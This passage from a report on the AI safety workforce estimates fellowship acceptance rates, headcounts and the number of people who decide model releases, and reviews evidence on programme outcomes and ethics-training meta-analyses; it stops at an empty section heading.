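| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Computing infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

Four years earlier, MATS took a third of its applicants.

A programme's acceptance rate can understate an applicant's chance of getting a place somewhere, because the same people apply to many programmes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people all apply to the same ten fellowships, each with 30 places. Each fellowship accepts 3% of its applicants, but if nobody takes two places, 300 of the 1,000 people get one, a 30% chance. Estimating how many good candidates the field turns away would require matching applicants across programmes, and the programmes don't publish the data needed to do that.

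Żurek also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. The organisers may be setting their standard too high, or the remaining applicants may be unsuitable. Even the best assessments predict later performance only moderately well, so some rejected applicants would probably have done as well as some who were admitted.

Fewer people train for governance. Żurek counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for policy and governance work, and guesses that they produce graduates in the mid-hundreds each year. She can't give an exact number because some programmes offer governance mentors only in some years. At least a few of these fellowships left places empty despite plenty of applications.

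### How many posts there are

The field grew by about 700 people from 2022 to 2025, or some 230 a year, which gives a rough idea of how many posts open up. MATS alone, with about 120 fellows in each of three yearly cohorts, now trains around 360 people a year. Across all the research fellowships, there would be nine to eleven graduates for each new post at the 2025 pace. That ratio is too pessimistic, since it leaves out vacancies created when people quit and posts the count missed. If the real field were three times as large and grew at the same rate, there would be three or four graduates for each new post.

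Either way, a junior research post probably has several trained applicants, and many of them will care about safety, since the programmes select for it. That means a high replacement chance (*r* in the theory section's formula). A programme that sends one more junior researcher to a well-known employer may mostly change which capable person gets the job.

Kairos and Constellation say that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while posts for programme managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff and other generalists often attract five or fewer qualified applicants, even when hundreds apply. They count only about seven fellowships for people who don't want to do research, with around 300 fellows in 2026. They estimate that a few hundred people do non-research work of this kind in AI safety, compared with a few thousand researchers.

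Kairos and Constellation published these figures to announce a training programme for generalists, so they had an interest in showing a shortage. They also define "qualified" narrowly, requiring strong commitment to the mission and a good deal of knowledge about AI safety as well as general competence. A reader of Żurek's review objected that environmental, labour and health movements have tens of thousands of experienced organisers, and suggested that employers were looking in the wrong places. If an employer could teach an experienced manager enough about AI in two months, the shortage would be much smaller than it appears from these figures.

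### What employers say they lack

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. The interviewees described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. An organisation short of mentors therefore hires people who can already work alone, so fewer juniors get the experience that would make them senior. Some larger employers had the capacity to train more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

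Since these employers can't risk hiring mistakes, they rely heavily on references from people they know. Academic references help little because, as one employer said, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Fellowships are valuable partly because a mentor who has watched someone work for three months can tell an employer things that an interview would not reveal. Several employers, however, thought three months was still too short to tell whether a person could work independently.

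MATS also found that frontier companies separate safety research from the engineering that puts safety measures into products, and that they fill many of the engineering posts from their existing staff. These engineers have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, which they can learn to do only inside a company. This barrier matters for the release of models because a fellow who has published a good paper on a new safeguard may have no direct route to the team that decides how to use it.

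AI may reduce the demand for junior staff. Interviewees told MATS that experienced engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice when the output is badly designed. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. If they are right, programmes that mainly train juniors are preparing people for a shrinking number of jobs.

Żurek's review broadly agrees with MATS on mentors and identifies other shortages. Organisations struggle to find research managers and heads of operations, and a growing organisation without a head of operations may be unable to hire anyone else. She cites an analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board in which nearly half of the posts at AI companies required information security skills, which few programmes teach. She acknowledges that her review relies heavily on MATS and its staff, so its agreement with MATS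 is weaker evidence than it appears.

For governance, both sources describe a lack of people who understand how government works and can also follow a technical argument. MATS's interviewees said many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how regulators operate. Much of that knowledge comes only from working in government, which supports the case for programmes such as Horizon's that place fellows there. Żurek says experienced political operators are also lacking. Governance employers also have fewer candidates to choose from, because a post may require a particular citizenship, a security clearance, a law degree or a home in Washington or Brussels.

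There is much less evidence on governance than on research. MATS interviewed fewer people about governance and warns that its conclusions rest on a small sample. The most thorough public account Żurek found of what governance employers want dates from 2023, before most current programmes reached their present size, and some of her newer information is unpublished. She is least sure about this area of all those she reviewed. A donor choosing between a technical fellowship and a governance fellowship therefore has little data on the governance one, which aims more directly at official decisions.

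### People outside the field

The talent pool for AI companies and governments is larger than the AI safety field. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) looks for talent in IT consultancies, which employ about three million people. The paper assembles a sample of firms that work on machine learning, estimates the number of researchers from LinkedIn profiles, and tests some of them in a work trial lasting several days. The hope is that funders could hire such people for safety work. Passing the trial shows technical skill but not concern about risk, so this approach could help with a shortage of engineers without making decisions more careful.

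Many AI researchers who don't work on safety are worried about it too. According to Qureshi, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent put the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster at 5% or more, and between a third and a half of respondents put it at 10% or more.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, estimates that top AI companies employ on the order of 5,000 researchers. If they held the same views as Grace's respondents, about 1,700 to 2,500 of them would put the risk at 10% or more, several times Olson's estimate of the number of safety staff. Their views may well differ, though, since people who fear disaster may avoid these companies or may join them to prevent it. Someone who puts the risk at 10%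 can also still vote to release a model. But if even a few hundred such people already work near the relevant decisions, helping them be heard may matter more than finding others.

### Technical staff in government

Governments employ few people to work on the safety of advanced AI. The September 2025 lists have 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute (50 technical and 25 on governance), 50 at the European AI Office, and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI by October 2026). That makes 135, about 12% of the field, or one for every 80 employees of the four companies in Olson's estimate. These figures are an outsider's estimates of how many people work on safety, not official staff totals. They are also a year old, and one large hiring round could make the US figure far too low.

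A programme can make a visible difference in bodies this small. Horizon's latest cohort of 35 is more than three times the number listed for the US centre, although the fellows are spread across many offices and some go to think tanks.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile for donors, states that less than 1% of people who complete a doctorate in AI go into government, and attributes this to low pay and slow, confusing hiring. The profile gives neither a date nor a source for the figure, so it is best taken as a sign that very few do. The figure also leaves out people who enter government later in their careers or without a doctorate, though an engineer with ten years' experience and no doctorate could be well suited to questioning a company's test results for a congressional office.

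### A rough count of people with decision rights

None of these counts covers the people who can stop a model. The nearest published figure comes from David Luan, who headed Amazon's research lab for artificial general intelligence. In a 2025 interview, which the draft treaty quotes, he said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the huge computing budget needed to develop a frontier model. He was talking about skill, so his figure may include engineers who have no say over a release and leave out company directors who have never trained a model but can vote to dismiss the chief executive.

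The table gives a rough estimate, and all its inputs are guesses about how many organisations matter and how many people in each have formal authority. For companies, it includes chief executives, directors and the few executives who can hold back a release. For governments, it includes the leaders, ministers and agency heads who could block a model or set binding rules, and the few legislators who control whether a bill reaches a vote.

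| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| People with decision rights in each | 8 | 15 | 20 |
| Governments able to bind such a company | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| People with decision rights in each | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Total** | **70** | **250** | **540** |

The middle estimate is less than a quarter of the 1,100 people in the narrow count of the field, and perhaps a tenth of the wider estimates. The total depends heavily on who is included. Adding all 535 members of the US Congress would roughly double the high estimate, but few of them could change a decision alone. Counting only people who can usually decide by themselves would cut the total to a few dozen, mostly chief executives and heads of government.

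If people stay in these 250 posts for five years on average, about 50 become vacant each year worldwide. Fellowships will produce 40 to 50 graduates for each of those vacancies in 2026, and most of the posts will go to people with decades of experience in business or politics. Few recent fellows can therefore expect to hold a decision right soon, but many more could advise someone who does. If each of the 250 decision-makers relies on five close advisers, another 1,250 people might influence decisions. Some of these advisory posts, such as legislative aide, are open to people in their twenties.

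## What the programmes' own records show

Most well-known programmes report that a large majority of their alumni go on to relevant work. These reports help estimate p₁, the share of participants who take a relevant post, but they seldom contain evidence on p₀, the share who would have taken one anyway.

### Published outcomes

Some of the figures come from surveys and others from advertisements. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024 and published the response rate. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* combines a survey with online searches for everyone accepted onto one course. Talos Network's figure comes from *Support Talos AI policy placements*, an appeal for donations to a European fellowship in AI policy. LASR Labs, which runs a 13-week research programme in London, gives its figure in a call for applications, as do Anthropic and, for its more recent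 figure, MATS. BlueDot Impact's current figure is on its home page. The Horizon figure comes from Founders Pledge, which was recommending Horizon to donors, and the TechCongress figure comes from its founder, in Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes*.

| Programme | Outcome | Share | Count | Response rate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four programmes | Working on AI alignment, employed or independent | 78% | About 56 of 72 respondents | 46% | 2024 |
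| MATS, alumni from before 2025 | Working directly in AI safety or security | 80% | – | – | 2026 |
| Anthropic Fellows, past cohorts | Joined Anthropic to work full time on safety | Over 35% | – | – | 2026 |
| BlueDot, 2022 course | Working roughly full time on AI safety | 36% | 123 of 342 accepted | – | 2024 |
| BlueDot, all courses | In an "impactful role" within six months | 25% | – | – | 2026 |
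| Talos | In a role contributing directly to AI policy or safety | 70% | 58 of 83 | – | 2022–2025 |
| LASR Labs | Went on to work in AI safety or security | 90% | – | – | 2026 |
| Horizon | Stayed in policy or public service after the fellowship | 100% | – | – | Undated |
| TechCongress | Moved into public service or non-profits | Two-thirds | – | – | 2026 |

The table can't be used to rank the programmes, because each counts something different. When MATS followed up the 36 people in a 2024 extension of its fellowship, 61% were working full time on AI safety within five months and another 22% were doing some related work. An organiser could fairly report either 61% or 83%. The 78% in the larger MATS survey combines the 49% who had a job or internship in alignment with the 29% who were doing research independently. The 49% is more relevant to readers interested in companies and governments.

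Missing replies create more uncertainty than definitions do. The 72 people who answered MATS's survey were 46% of about 157 alumni. If none of the other 85 worked on alignment, the true share was 36%, and if all of them did, it was 90%. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true share was probably somewhat below the 78% found among respondents, though the later figure of 80% suggests that it wasn't far below.

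MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and received 123 replies. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound. Its analysis also gives conflicting figures for the share of respondents working at AI safety organisations. The table shows at least 83% for every cohort, but the text gives a range that starts at 50%.

When asked how MATS had helped them, respondents most often cited better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional contacts (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The last three can help someone get a job without making them better at it.

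BlueDot's study of its 2022 course is unusually clear about who was counted. The organisers accepted 342 of 450 applicants, 18 of whom were already working on AI safety. Two years later, 123 of the 342 were working on AI safety, including 105 newcomers. Of these newcomers, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had different plans or none, and the organisers believed that most of them would not have entered the field without the course. The course cost roughly £440 a student, or about £150,000 in total. That is £1,400 for each of the 105 newcomers, or £7,500 each if only those 20 are counted.

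Even the figure of 20 may overstate the course's effect. ChatGPT came out during those two years and the field grew quickly, so some people who had never planned to work on AI safety would have changed their minds without the course. BlueDot could have checked this by looking up what the 108 applicants it had turned down went on to do.

BlueDot now reports that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define the term. A quarter of its 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, more than twice the narrow count of the whole field. Either the definition is very broad or the 25% applies to only some alumni.

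Anthropic's figure depends on its own hiring decisions. A four-month fellowship works as a long job trial, and the company might have hired some of the fellows without it. Anthropic also reports that over 65% of all its fellows have published work from the fellowship. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that more than 80% of the first cohort produced papers. The overall share may be lower only because recent fellows haven't finished writing.

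Horizon pays its fellows' salaries, which makes its record of finding a host for every fellow less impressive. What fellows do after the funding ends is more informative. Founders Pledge reported that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service, and that every fellow it interviewed said Horizon had affected their decision to enter the field. However, it thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers. Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows at that point. By July 2026 it had more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University.

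Roll Call reported that TechCongress had placed 140 people by early 2026, but the programme's own application page gives the number as 95. The programme's two-thirds figure counts people in any kind of public service or non-profit work, not only work on AI. Anyone in the remaining third who returned to a technology company might still influence its decisions about AI.

Some programmes publish no rate. ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, quotes 12 satisfied fellows in *Alumni outcomes* and names 27 of its more than 200 alumni. The list is partly out of date, because it places one alumna at GovAI while a profile on the same page gives her current employer as Microsoft.

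### Clay's dataset of nine fellowships

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay went through 647 LinkedIn profiles by hand, all of people who had listed one of nine fellowships: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Tarbell, Apart, PIBBSS and IAPS. He chose these fellowships because he thought each could lead directly to a job.

He estimated that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them in non-profits. He made the estimate quickly, using AI tools to extract the data. He had no formal definition of AI safety work and used his own judgement to decide what counted. When readers said the figure seemed high, he pointed out that MATS had reported a similar one. This is weak support for his estimate because a third of his profiles belong to MATS fellows.

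Clay had firmer data on how often people take more than one fellowship. Of the 647 fellows, 139 (21.5%) had done another, 80 beforehand and 72 afterwards, including 13 who had done one both before and after. One in five ERA fellows went on to a further fellowship, compared with 7% of MATS fellows. Clay thought repeat fellowships looked inefficient. A reader replied that changing career may take some people six months instead of three, and two fellowships in a row would fund that. Two programmes can each count the same person as a success.

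A reader also asked how many alumni now work at the companies building the most powerful AI. Clay estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, not counting those on safety teams, but gave no breakdown by company or role. In MATS's 2024 survey, only one of 72 respondents (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities, meaning making systems more powerful. Two more alumni said the same after the survey had closed, which would raise the share to 4.1%. These alumni may be speeding up the development that many of the programmes' funders fear, or they may be urging caution in teams where few others do.

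LinkedIn data probably make the programmes look more successful than they are. Someone who works in AI safety has a good reason to list a safety fellowship, while someone who has moved into banking may leave it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 alumni stay in the field and 40 leave. If 90% of those who stay list the fellowship but 45% of those who leave do, a researcher will find 54 stayers and 18 leavers, and conclude that 75% stayed.

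Clay suspects that people leave less prestigious fellowships off their profiles, so he may have undercounted earlier ones. Outdated profiles can show jobs that people have left. His dataset also includes current fellows, who have had no chance yet to leave the field or take another fellowship. Officials who work on national security may have no public profile, which would hide some of the placements that matter most here. FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes* describes a study of US government technology fellows in which a "surprising number" could not be traced online within a year of finishing.

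### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited what 17 programmes had published about their results. It covered ARENA, AI Safety Camp, ERA and others, as well as every programme in the table above except TechCongress. The auditor used AI to find the claims and then checked each figure against the programme's website.

| What the programme had published | Programmes, out of 17 |
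|---|---|
| A comparison group, control group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Caveats alongside its main figure | 2 |

Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them had only asked their participants. Several programmes gave different figures in different places, such as a blog and a job advertisement. The auditor did not suspect dishonesty, and noted that most programmes are small, last less than six months and have no staff trained in evaluation.

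The best-funded programmes were generally the least open. AI Safety Camp runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder, yet it was the only one of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. According to the assessment, the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, some of whom may not have needed it. A MATS staff member suggested that the camp was more open because, after mostly failing to raise funds, it needed the evidence more than richer organisations did.

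The audit covered only what programmes had made public, so it shows that an outsider can't tell whether the programmes work, not that they fail. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training and was not among the 17, responded by publishing an assessment it had previously used only to apply for funding. It also said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of the alumni who answered said they would have taken part without pay. The stipend in summer 2023 was $4,800 a month. The auditor thought the 30% figure might be the most important number in the survey, because people willing to work unpaid for months on AI safety would probably have found a way into the field anyway. If all of them would have, p₀ is at least 30%, and the programme can claim at most 48 of the 78 percentage points it reported, with the rest due to selection.

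Willingness to work unpaid is only a rough guide to p₀. Some of the 30% may have been willing because they saw the mentoring as their only way into the field. Some of the other 70% may have needed the money for rent but would still have found work in the field without MATS.

### How the programmes replied

The MATS staff member said the programme's main aim was to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to find people who would never have got there alone. Someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years will value each month saved. In the 2024 survey, 14% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by one to six months, and 10% said by more than six. If 60 people each start useful work six months early, the field gains 30 person-years of work, even if all 60 would have entered it eventually. The auditor accepted this argument and pointed out that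 aiming for speed makes the programme easier to evaluate, because researchers can compare how long admitted and rejected applicants take to find their first job.

The staff member also mentioned new organisations. The head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. A founder of Timaeus, a research group, thought MATS had brought the group's work forward by more than a year. One such organisation could matter more than dozens of placements. These are self-reports, but they are more credible than a general impression that a course was helpful, because founders can usually say where they met their colleagues and who first funded them.

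Funders may know more about the programmes than the public does. Coefficient Giving has evaluated MATS in detail several times but has not published the evaluations, according to the staff member, who thought that outside evaluators might do a worse job because few of them understand AI safety research. Critics in the discussion answered that nobody can check an unpublished evaluation. They also said that a funder choosing between grants asks a different question from an evaluator estimating one programme's effects.

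Early results can also mislead. People in the field still disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, has made AI safer or more dangerous. A fellowship that produced many papers on it could look very successful even if it had done harm. This is a good reason to distrust the counts of papers and jobs that the programmes use to advertise themselves.

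The programmes have a stronger case against lotteries. MATS's mentors are unpaid and choose their own fellows, and some might leave if a lottery assigned them weaker ones. But the auditor did not ask for a lottery, and a study of past applicants would change nothing for any mentor or fellow.

### How a near-miss study would work

The auditor proposed a near-miss comparison of past applicants to the programmes, both accepted and rejected. The main outcome would be whether someone works full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and the second would be publications. Researchers can find both online, so they don't need surveys. Readers suggested that the researchers publish their definitions before seeing any data, and that whoever classifies the jobs should not know which applicants got in.

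Researchers would then order applicants by score and look for a jump in the outcome at the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 70 and, after 18 months, 50% of applicants who scored 65 to 69 work in the field, compared with 62% of those who scored 70 to 74. If the share rises by one percentage point with each extra point of score among people on the same side of the cut-off, differences in ability would explain 5 of the 12 percentage points, and the programme's estimated effect would be the remaining 7.

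The method works best if scores near the cut-off depend partly on luck, as they probably do in AI safety. When a senior researcher looked back at 60 junior researchers, their ratings had typically changed by more than a point on a ten-point scale. The two who turned out strongest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

MATS's selection process shows how awkward the details can be. For its largest track in summer 2026, it calculated a score for each applicant:

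*score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills*

The top 600 or so applicants went through to the final stage, where mentors ranked the people who had applied to them and about 120 received offers. The clear cut-off is at 600, but only one in five people above it got a place, and probably fewer of those just above it. If the fellowship raised someone's chance of working in AI safety by 20 percentage points, the gap between people just above and just below the cut-off would be at most 4 points. Detecting a gap that small would require more people than applied. Researchers would do better to compare the last person on each mentor's list who received an offer with the first who did not.

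Sample size is a problem for every programme. A simple comparison needs about 90 people on each side of the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 70%, at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference between 50% and 60%, it needs about 385 on each side. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA about 30. If each cohort supplied ten close cases on each side, researchers would need 9 cohorts to detect the larger difference and 39 to detect the smaller one.

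The auditor therefore suggested pooling several programmes. Because their scales differ, researchers could measure how far above or below their own programme's cut-off each applicant scored. A pooled study could show whether such fellowships help in general, but not which ones do. It would also mix scores that mean different things. One reader who had hired technical staff described a panel whose members had different ideas of a strong candidate, though this wasn't apparent from their final scores.

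Privacy law adds a further step, because applicants gave their details to be considered for a programme, not to have researchers follow their careers. The auditor said programmes should either ask past applicants for fresh consent or document why the research is a legitimate use of the data, and should remove names before analysis. A consent box on future application forms would avoid the problem.

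Near-miss comparisons have other weaknesses that a larger sample would not fix. Some rejected applicants join another programme, so the study would partly compare one fellowship with the next best option. It would also not show how much the programme helps its strongest fellows. An organiser from ML4Good said that a class of 15 is run for its best three members, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that nobody comparable to them is ever rejected. When another reader raised a similar point, the auditor answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may change their careers least. Neither the organiser nor the auditor gave data to settle this.

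### What comparisons with unsuccessful applicants have found

A well-known example of the design comes from research funding. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared recent PhDs in the Netherlands whose applications for early-career grants had scored just above or just below the funding line. Reviewers had rated the two groups almost equally, but over the next eight years those just above the line won more than twice as much further research money as those just below it, a gap of about €180,000.

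Bol and colleagues found no evidence that the winners did better later because of what the first grant had helped them achieve. Having won once seemed to be an advantage in itself. Part of the gap between winners and people who had narrowly lost also arose because the latter applied for further grants less often.

AI safety fellowships could have the same two effects. If a near-miss study found that MATS greatly improves people's job prospects, part of the reason could be that employers trust the name, as the alumni who credited their résumés and references suggest. Rejection could also discourage good people. Either effect could put fellows ahead of near-misses even if the fellowship had taught them nothing.

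*How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?*, by the People Lab, a research group at Harvard, studies programmes closer to Horizon and TechCongress. It followed more than 2,000 applicants to four US public service fellowships, including the Presidential Management Fellows, and compared fellows with finalists who had not taken part. It used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time. In an invented example, if government employment rises from 20% to 70% among fellows and from 20% to 40% among finalists, the estimated effect is 30 percentage points.

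The People Lab's *Getting your foot in the door* (2025) found that fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than rejected finalists to hold a government job in the year after the fellowship. The gap then shrank but was still there eight years after the fellowship had begun. The finalists were more likely to have gone into universities, consulting, law or other private work. The career histories came from public online profiles, so the study needed no replies from rejected applicants, though some of LinkedIn's biases apply.

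This is the best available evidence that a fellowship can move people into government who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. The result may not fully apply to Horizon, since none of the four programmes concentrates on AI, and AI specialists can earn far more outside government. The fellows may also have been stronger or keener than the finalists in ways that showed only later. Still, the study shows that the missing comparison, between fellows and finalists, is practical to make.

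### From posts to decisions

A near-miss study would estimate p₀, but not how good the person who would otherwise have been hired was, which only employers can help assess. In the discussion of the audit, the auditor suggested asking hiring managers who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. 80,000 Hours had come closest to this by reporting 15 cases in which an employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

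Job titles could then show how many alumni reach influential posts. Talos Network aims to have more than 400 graduates by 2030, with more than 200 moving into AI policy careers and at least 10 in highly significant roles as a result of its work. If it exactly meets those targets, 5% of the people it moves into AI policy would reach such a role. That is half the share assumed for *q* in the invented example.

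None of the programmes' figures covers decisions that alumni made or influenced after starting a job. The closest example is Anthropic's account of the fellow whose defence against jailbreaks the company later used, but the fellow did that work during a research fellowship, not in a job with a say over releases. A programme could ask alumni to record their advice on a particular bill or model before the outcome was known, and separately ask a colleague whether the advice had changed anything. Much of this information would be confidential, and the most influential alumni would often be the least free to share it.

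## Ethics courses measured by tests and hypothetical cases

The programmes' records count the jobs that alumni get but do not show whether anyone learned to judge difficult cases better. Other professions have studied that question for decades. US research bodies began to require ethics training for grant-funded scientists in the early 1990s, after serious cases of misconduct (Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues, *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training*, 2021). Teachers of these courses, and of similar ones for doctors, engineers and managers, often tested their students to see whether the teaching had worked. The results are relevant to *v*, the chance that a person's presence changes a given decision, though nearly all come from written answers rather than conduct at work.

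### How a study works

In *A sensemaking approach to ethics training for scientists*, Mumford, Connelly and colleagues tested a two-day course on 59 doctoral students in the biological and social sciences. The course teaches students to make sense of an ethical problem by asking what caused it, which personal and professional goals are involved and what their own experience suggests. They practise on cases with other students. The participants took tests of ethical decision-making before the course, after it and again later. The results gave preliminary evidence that the course worked.

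Tests vary a great deal between studies. Some measure knowledge, for example with a multiple-choice question about which item on a list does not count as a contribution to a paper. Others measure judgement. *How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?* (van Loon, Crean and colleagues, 2026) quotes a question in which someone reviewing a manuscript for a journal finds an insight relevant to their own paper and has to choose the most appropriate of four actions. The Defining Issues Test, which many professions use, presents moral dilemmas and scores how far people rely on principles instead of self-interest or convention.

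Researchers then turn the scores into an effect size, which can mislead if only the students on the course took the tests. Suppose they gain 6 points and the standard deviation is 10, so the effect size is 0.6. If a similar group who took no course gains 3 points, perhaps because the questions are now familiar, the effect size attributable to the course is only 0.3.

Many studies have no such control group, and reviews often include them. *Effectiveness of medical ethics education* (Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues, 2021), for instance, included studies that had either tests before and after the teaching or an untreated comparison group.

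### Average effects

*A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (Antes, Murphy and colleagues, 2009) averaged the effect sizes from 26 evaluations of ethics courses for scientists and found a modest overall effect. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (Waples, Antes and colleagues, 2009) examined 25 programmes and concluded that they had a minimal effect on ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness.

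A 2017 meta-analysis of science ethics courses by Watts and colleagues was much larger than the 2009 one, with 66 studies and 10,069 participants. It found a higher average effect, and courses appeared to have improved over time. But the effect varied widely with what was tested. According to Katsarov and colleagues, it was 0.78 for knowledge, 0.39 for moral reasoning and 0.25 for moral judgement. An average of all three can rise when more researchers test knowledge, even if no course improves.

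In the same year, Medeiros, Watts and colleagues (2017) returned to business ethics in *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know*, which covered company training as well as university courses. They found some kinds of training especially effective, but also found considerable problems with many of the measures researchers used.

Katsarov and colleagues analysed 75 effect sizes from 30 studies in a narrower field, courses on research integrity. The overall average was 0.52. By type of learning, the averages were 0.64 for knowledge, 0.42 for sensitivity (noticing that a problem exists) and 0.41 for judgement. A statistical check suggested that three studies of judgement with weak results were missing from the published record, and adjusting for them lowered that average to 0.33. The average for behaviour was 0.69, but it comes from only five effect sizes, and the category includes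 what people planned to do and how confident they felt about doing it.

An effect of 0.33 standard deviations on judgement means the average trained person scores above about 63% of untrained people. In the theory section's example, an AI researcher had a 70% chance of judging a problem correctly and an 11% chance of getting through all four steps from noticing the problem to acting on it. If judgement follows a bell curve and the course moves the whole curve up by that amount, the 70% becomes about 80%, and the 11% becomes about 13%. This gain is small but larger than the one percentage point assumed earlier for a course for congressional staff. The estimate also assumes that people who do better on a written test judge equally well when a launch date is approaching.

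### What the stronger courses do

One analysis sorted 330 ethics programmes into eight types by their content and teaching methods. The gap between the types was fairly small:

| Type of programme | Average effect size |
|---|---|
| Practice in a professional decision process | 0.50 |
| Rules specific to one field | 0.46 |
| Adherence to general norms | 0.37 |
| General discussion | 0.31 |

Courses that taught field-specific rules did almost as well as those that gave practice in reasoning, so teaching rules may be worthwhile if people will use those rules at work. A course for AI company staff might therefore be more useful if it covered the company's own release thresholds rather than broad principles such as fairness and accountability.

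Working professionals seem to benefit from specific training. Medeiros and colleagues found that professional, focused workshops were especially effective in business. This is encouraging for programmes that train people already in office, but a boot camp with fifteen sessions on subjects from chips to schools lacks that focus.

Katsarov and colleagues found a much larger difference when they separated courses by how they used cases. In the courses they call deliberative, students discuss concrete ethical problems but leave out the psychological and emotional side. Courses they call practical also make students think about how they would deal with the problem themselves, including the pressures and feelings involved. Theoretical courses use no practical problems at all. The figures in brackets are the numbers of effect sizes:

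| Kind of course | Knowledge | Judgement | Attitudes, sensitivity and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 0.53 (8) | Too few | 0.30 (8) |
| Deliberative | 0.48 (12) | 0.13 (12) | 0.49 (11) |
| Practical | 1.01 (8) | 0.63 (11) | 0.69 (5) |

Courses that used case discussion had an average effect of 0.33 on judgement, too small to distinguish from zero, although many teachers regard thoughtful discussion of cases as the best way to teach ethics. Courses that used role play had a larger average effect, 0.62, though many courses used several methods at once.

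Of the programmes described earlier, Intelligence Rising comes closest to the practical kind, because its players must decide what to release while competing with other teams. BlueDot's course looks more like the deliberative kind, because participants discuss set readings by video each week, although they also write and plan. These comparisons cover only the format. A role-playing exercise about authorship disputes may teach quite different things from one about a race between AI companies.

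The table's pattern is also somewhat uncertain. Nobody assigned teachers to one style or another, so the practical courses may have had keener students or tests that matched their lessons more closely. Katsarov and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to invent a theory to fit the data. But they chose their final statistical models from hundreds they tried, using fewer than 30 effect sizes for each kind of learning. With so few data and so many models, some patterns will appear by chance.

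### Where the reviews disagree

The reviewers agree that students should do more than listen. They disagree about several choices that an organiser has to make.

Watts and colleagues found that courses of less than eight hours had an average effect of 0.61, while courses of 16 hours or more averaged 0.39. Katsarov and colleagues suspected that short courses only appeared more effective because they might mostly test knowledge, which is easy to improve, while long ones test judgement, which develops slowly. Their own averages don't support this. On judgement alone, courses under five hours averaged 0.85 and courses of 20 hours or more averaged 0.20, though the 0.85 is based on only three effect sizes. On attitudes, sensitivity and behaviour, the longest courses did better, averaging 0.72 against 0.34 for the shortest. An organiser can't conclude from these results that either short or long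 courses are better.

Earlier reviewers had listed teaching professional standards as a feature of good courses. Katsarov and colleagues found that it helped with knowledge, and courses in which students applied the standards averaged 0.81 on that measure. On judgement, the few courses that left standards out did better than those that applied them. Clear rules may let people stop thinking for themselves. This matters for AI, where many hard decisions concern results that existing rules did not anticipate.

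The advantage of teaching one discipline at a time disappeared when Katsarov and colleagues controlled for other differences between courses. Several reviewers had recommended separate teaching because engineers and social scientists face different cases, but there is no strong reason to separate lawyers and engineers in programmes that bring them together.

Antes and colleagues, and later Watts and colleagues, found that separate ethics courses did better than ethics lessons inside other courses. Computing departments often teach ethics inside other courses, and a direct comparison of the two approaches, described below, did not favour separate courses.

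Mumford and Connelly, who helped design the two-day course in reasoning strategies, also co-wrote the two meta-analyses from 2009 and the two from 2017. Their long experience makes them well qualified to review this kind of training, but they also had an interest in its success. Katsarov's separate group also found an advantage for active, practical courses, which makes the general conclusion more believable.

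### Courses that did nothing or may have done harm

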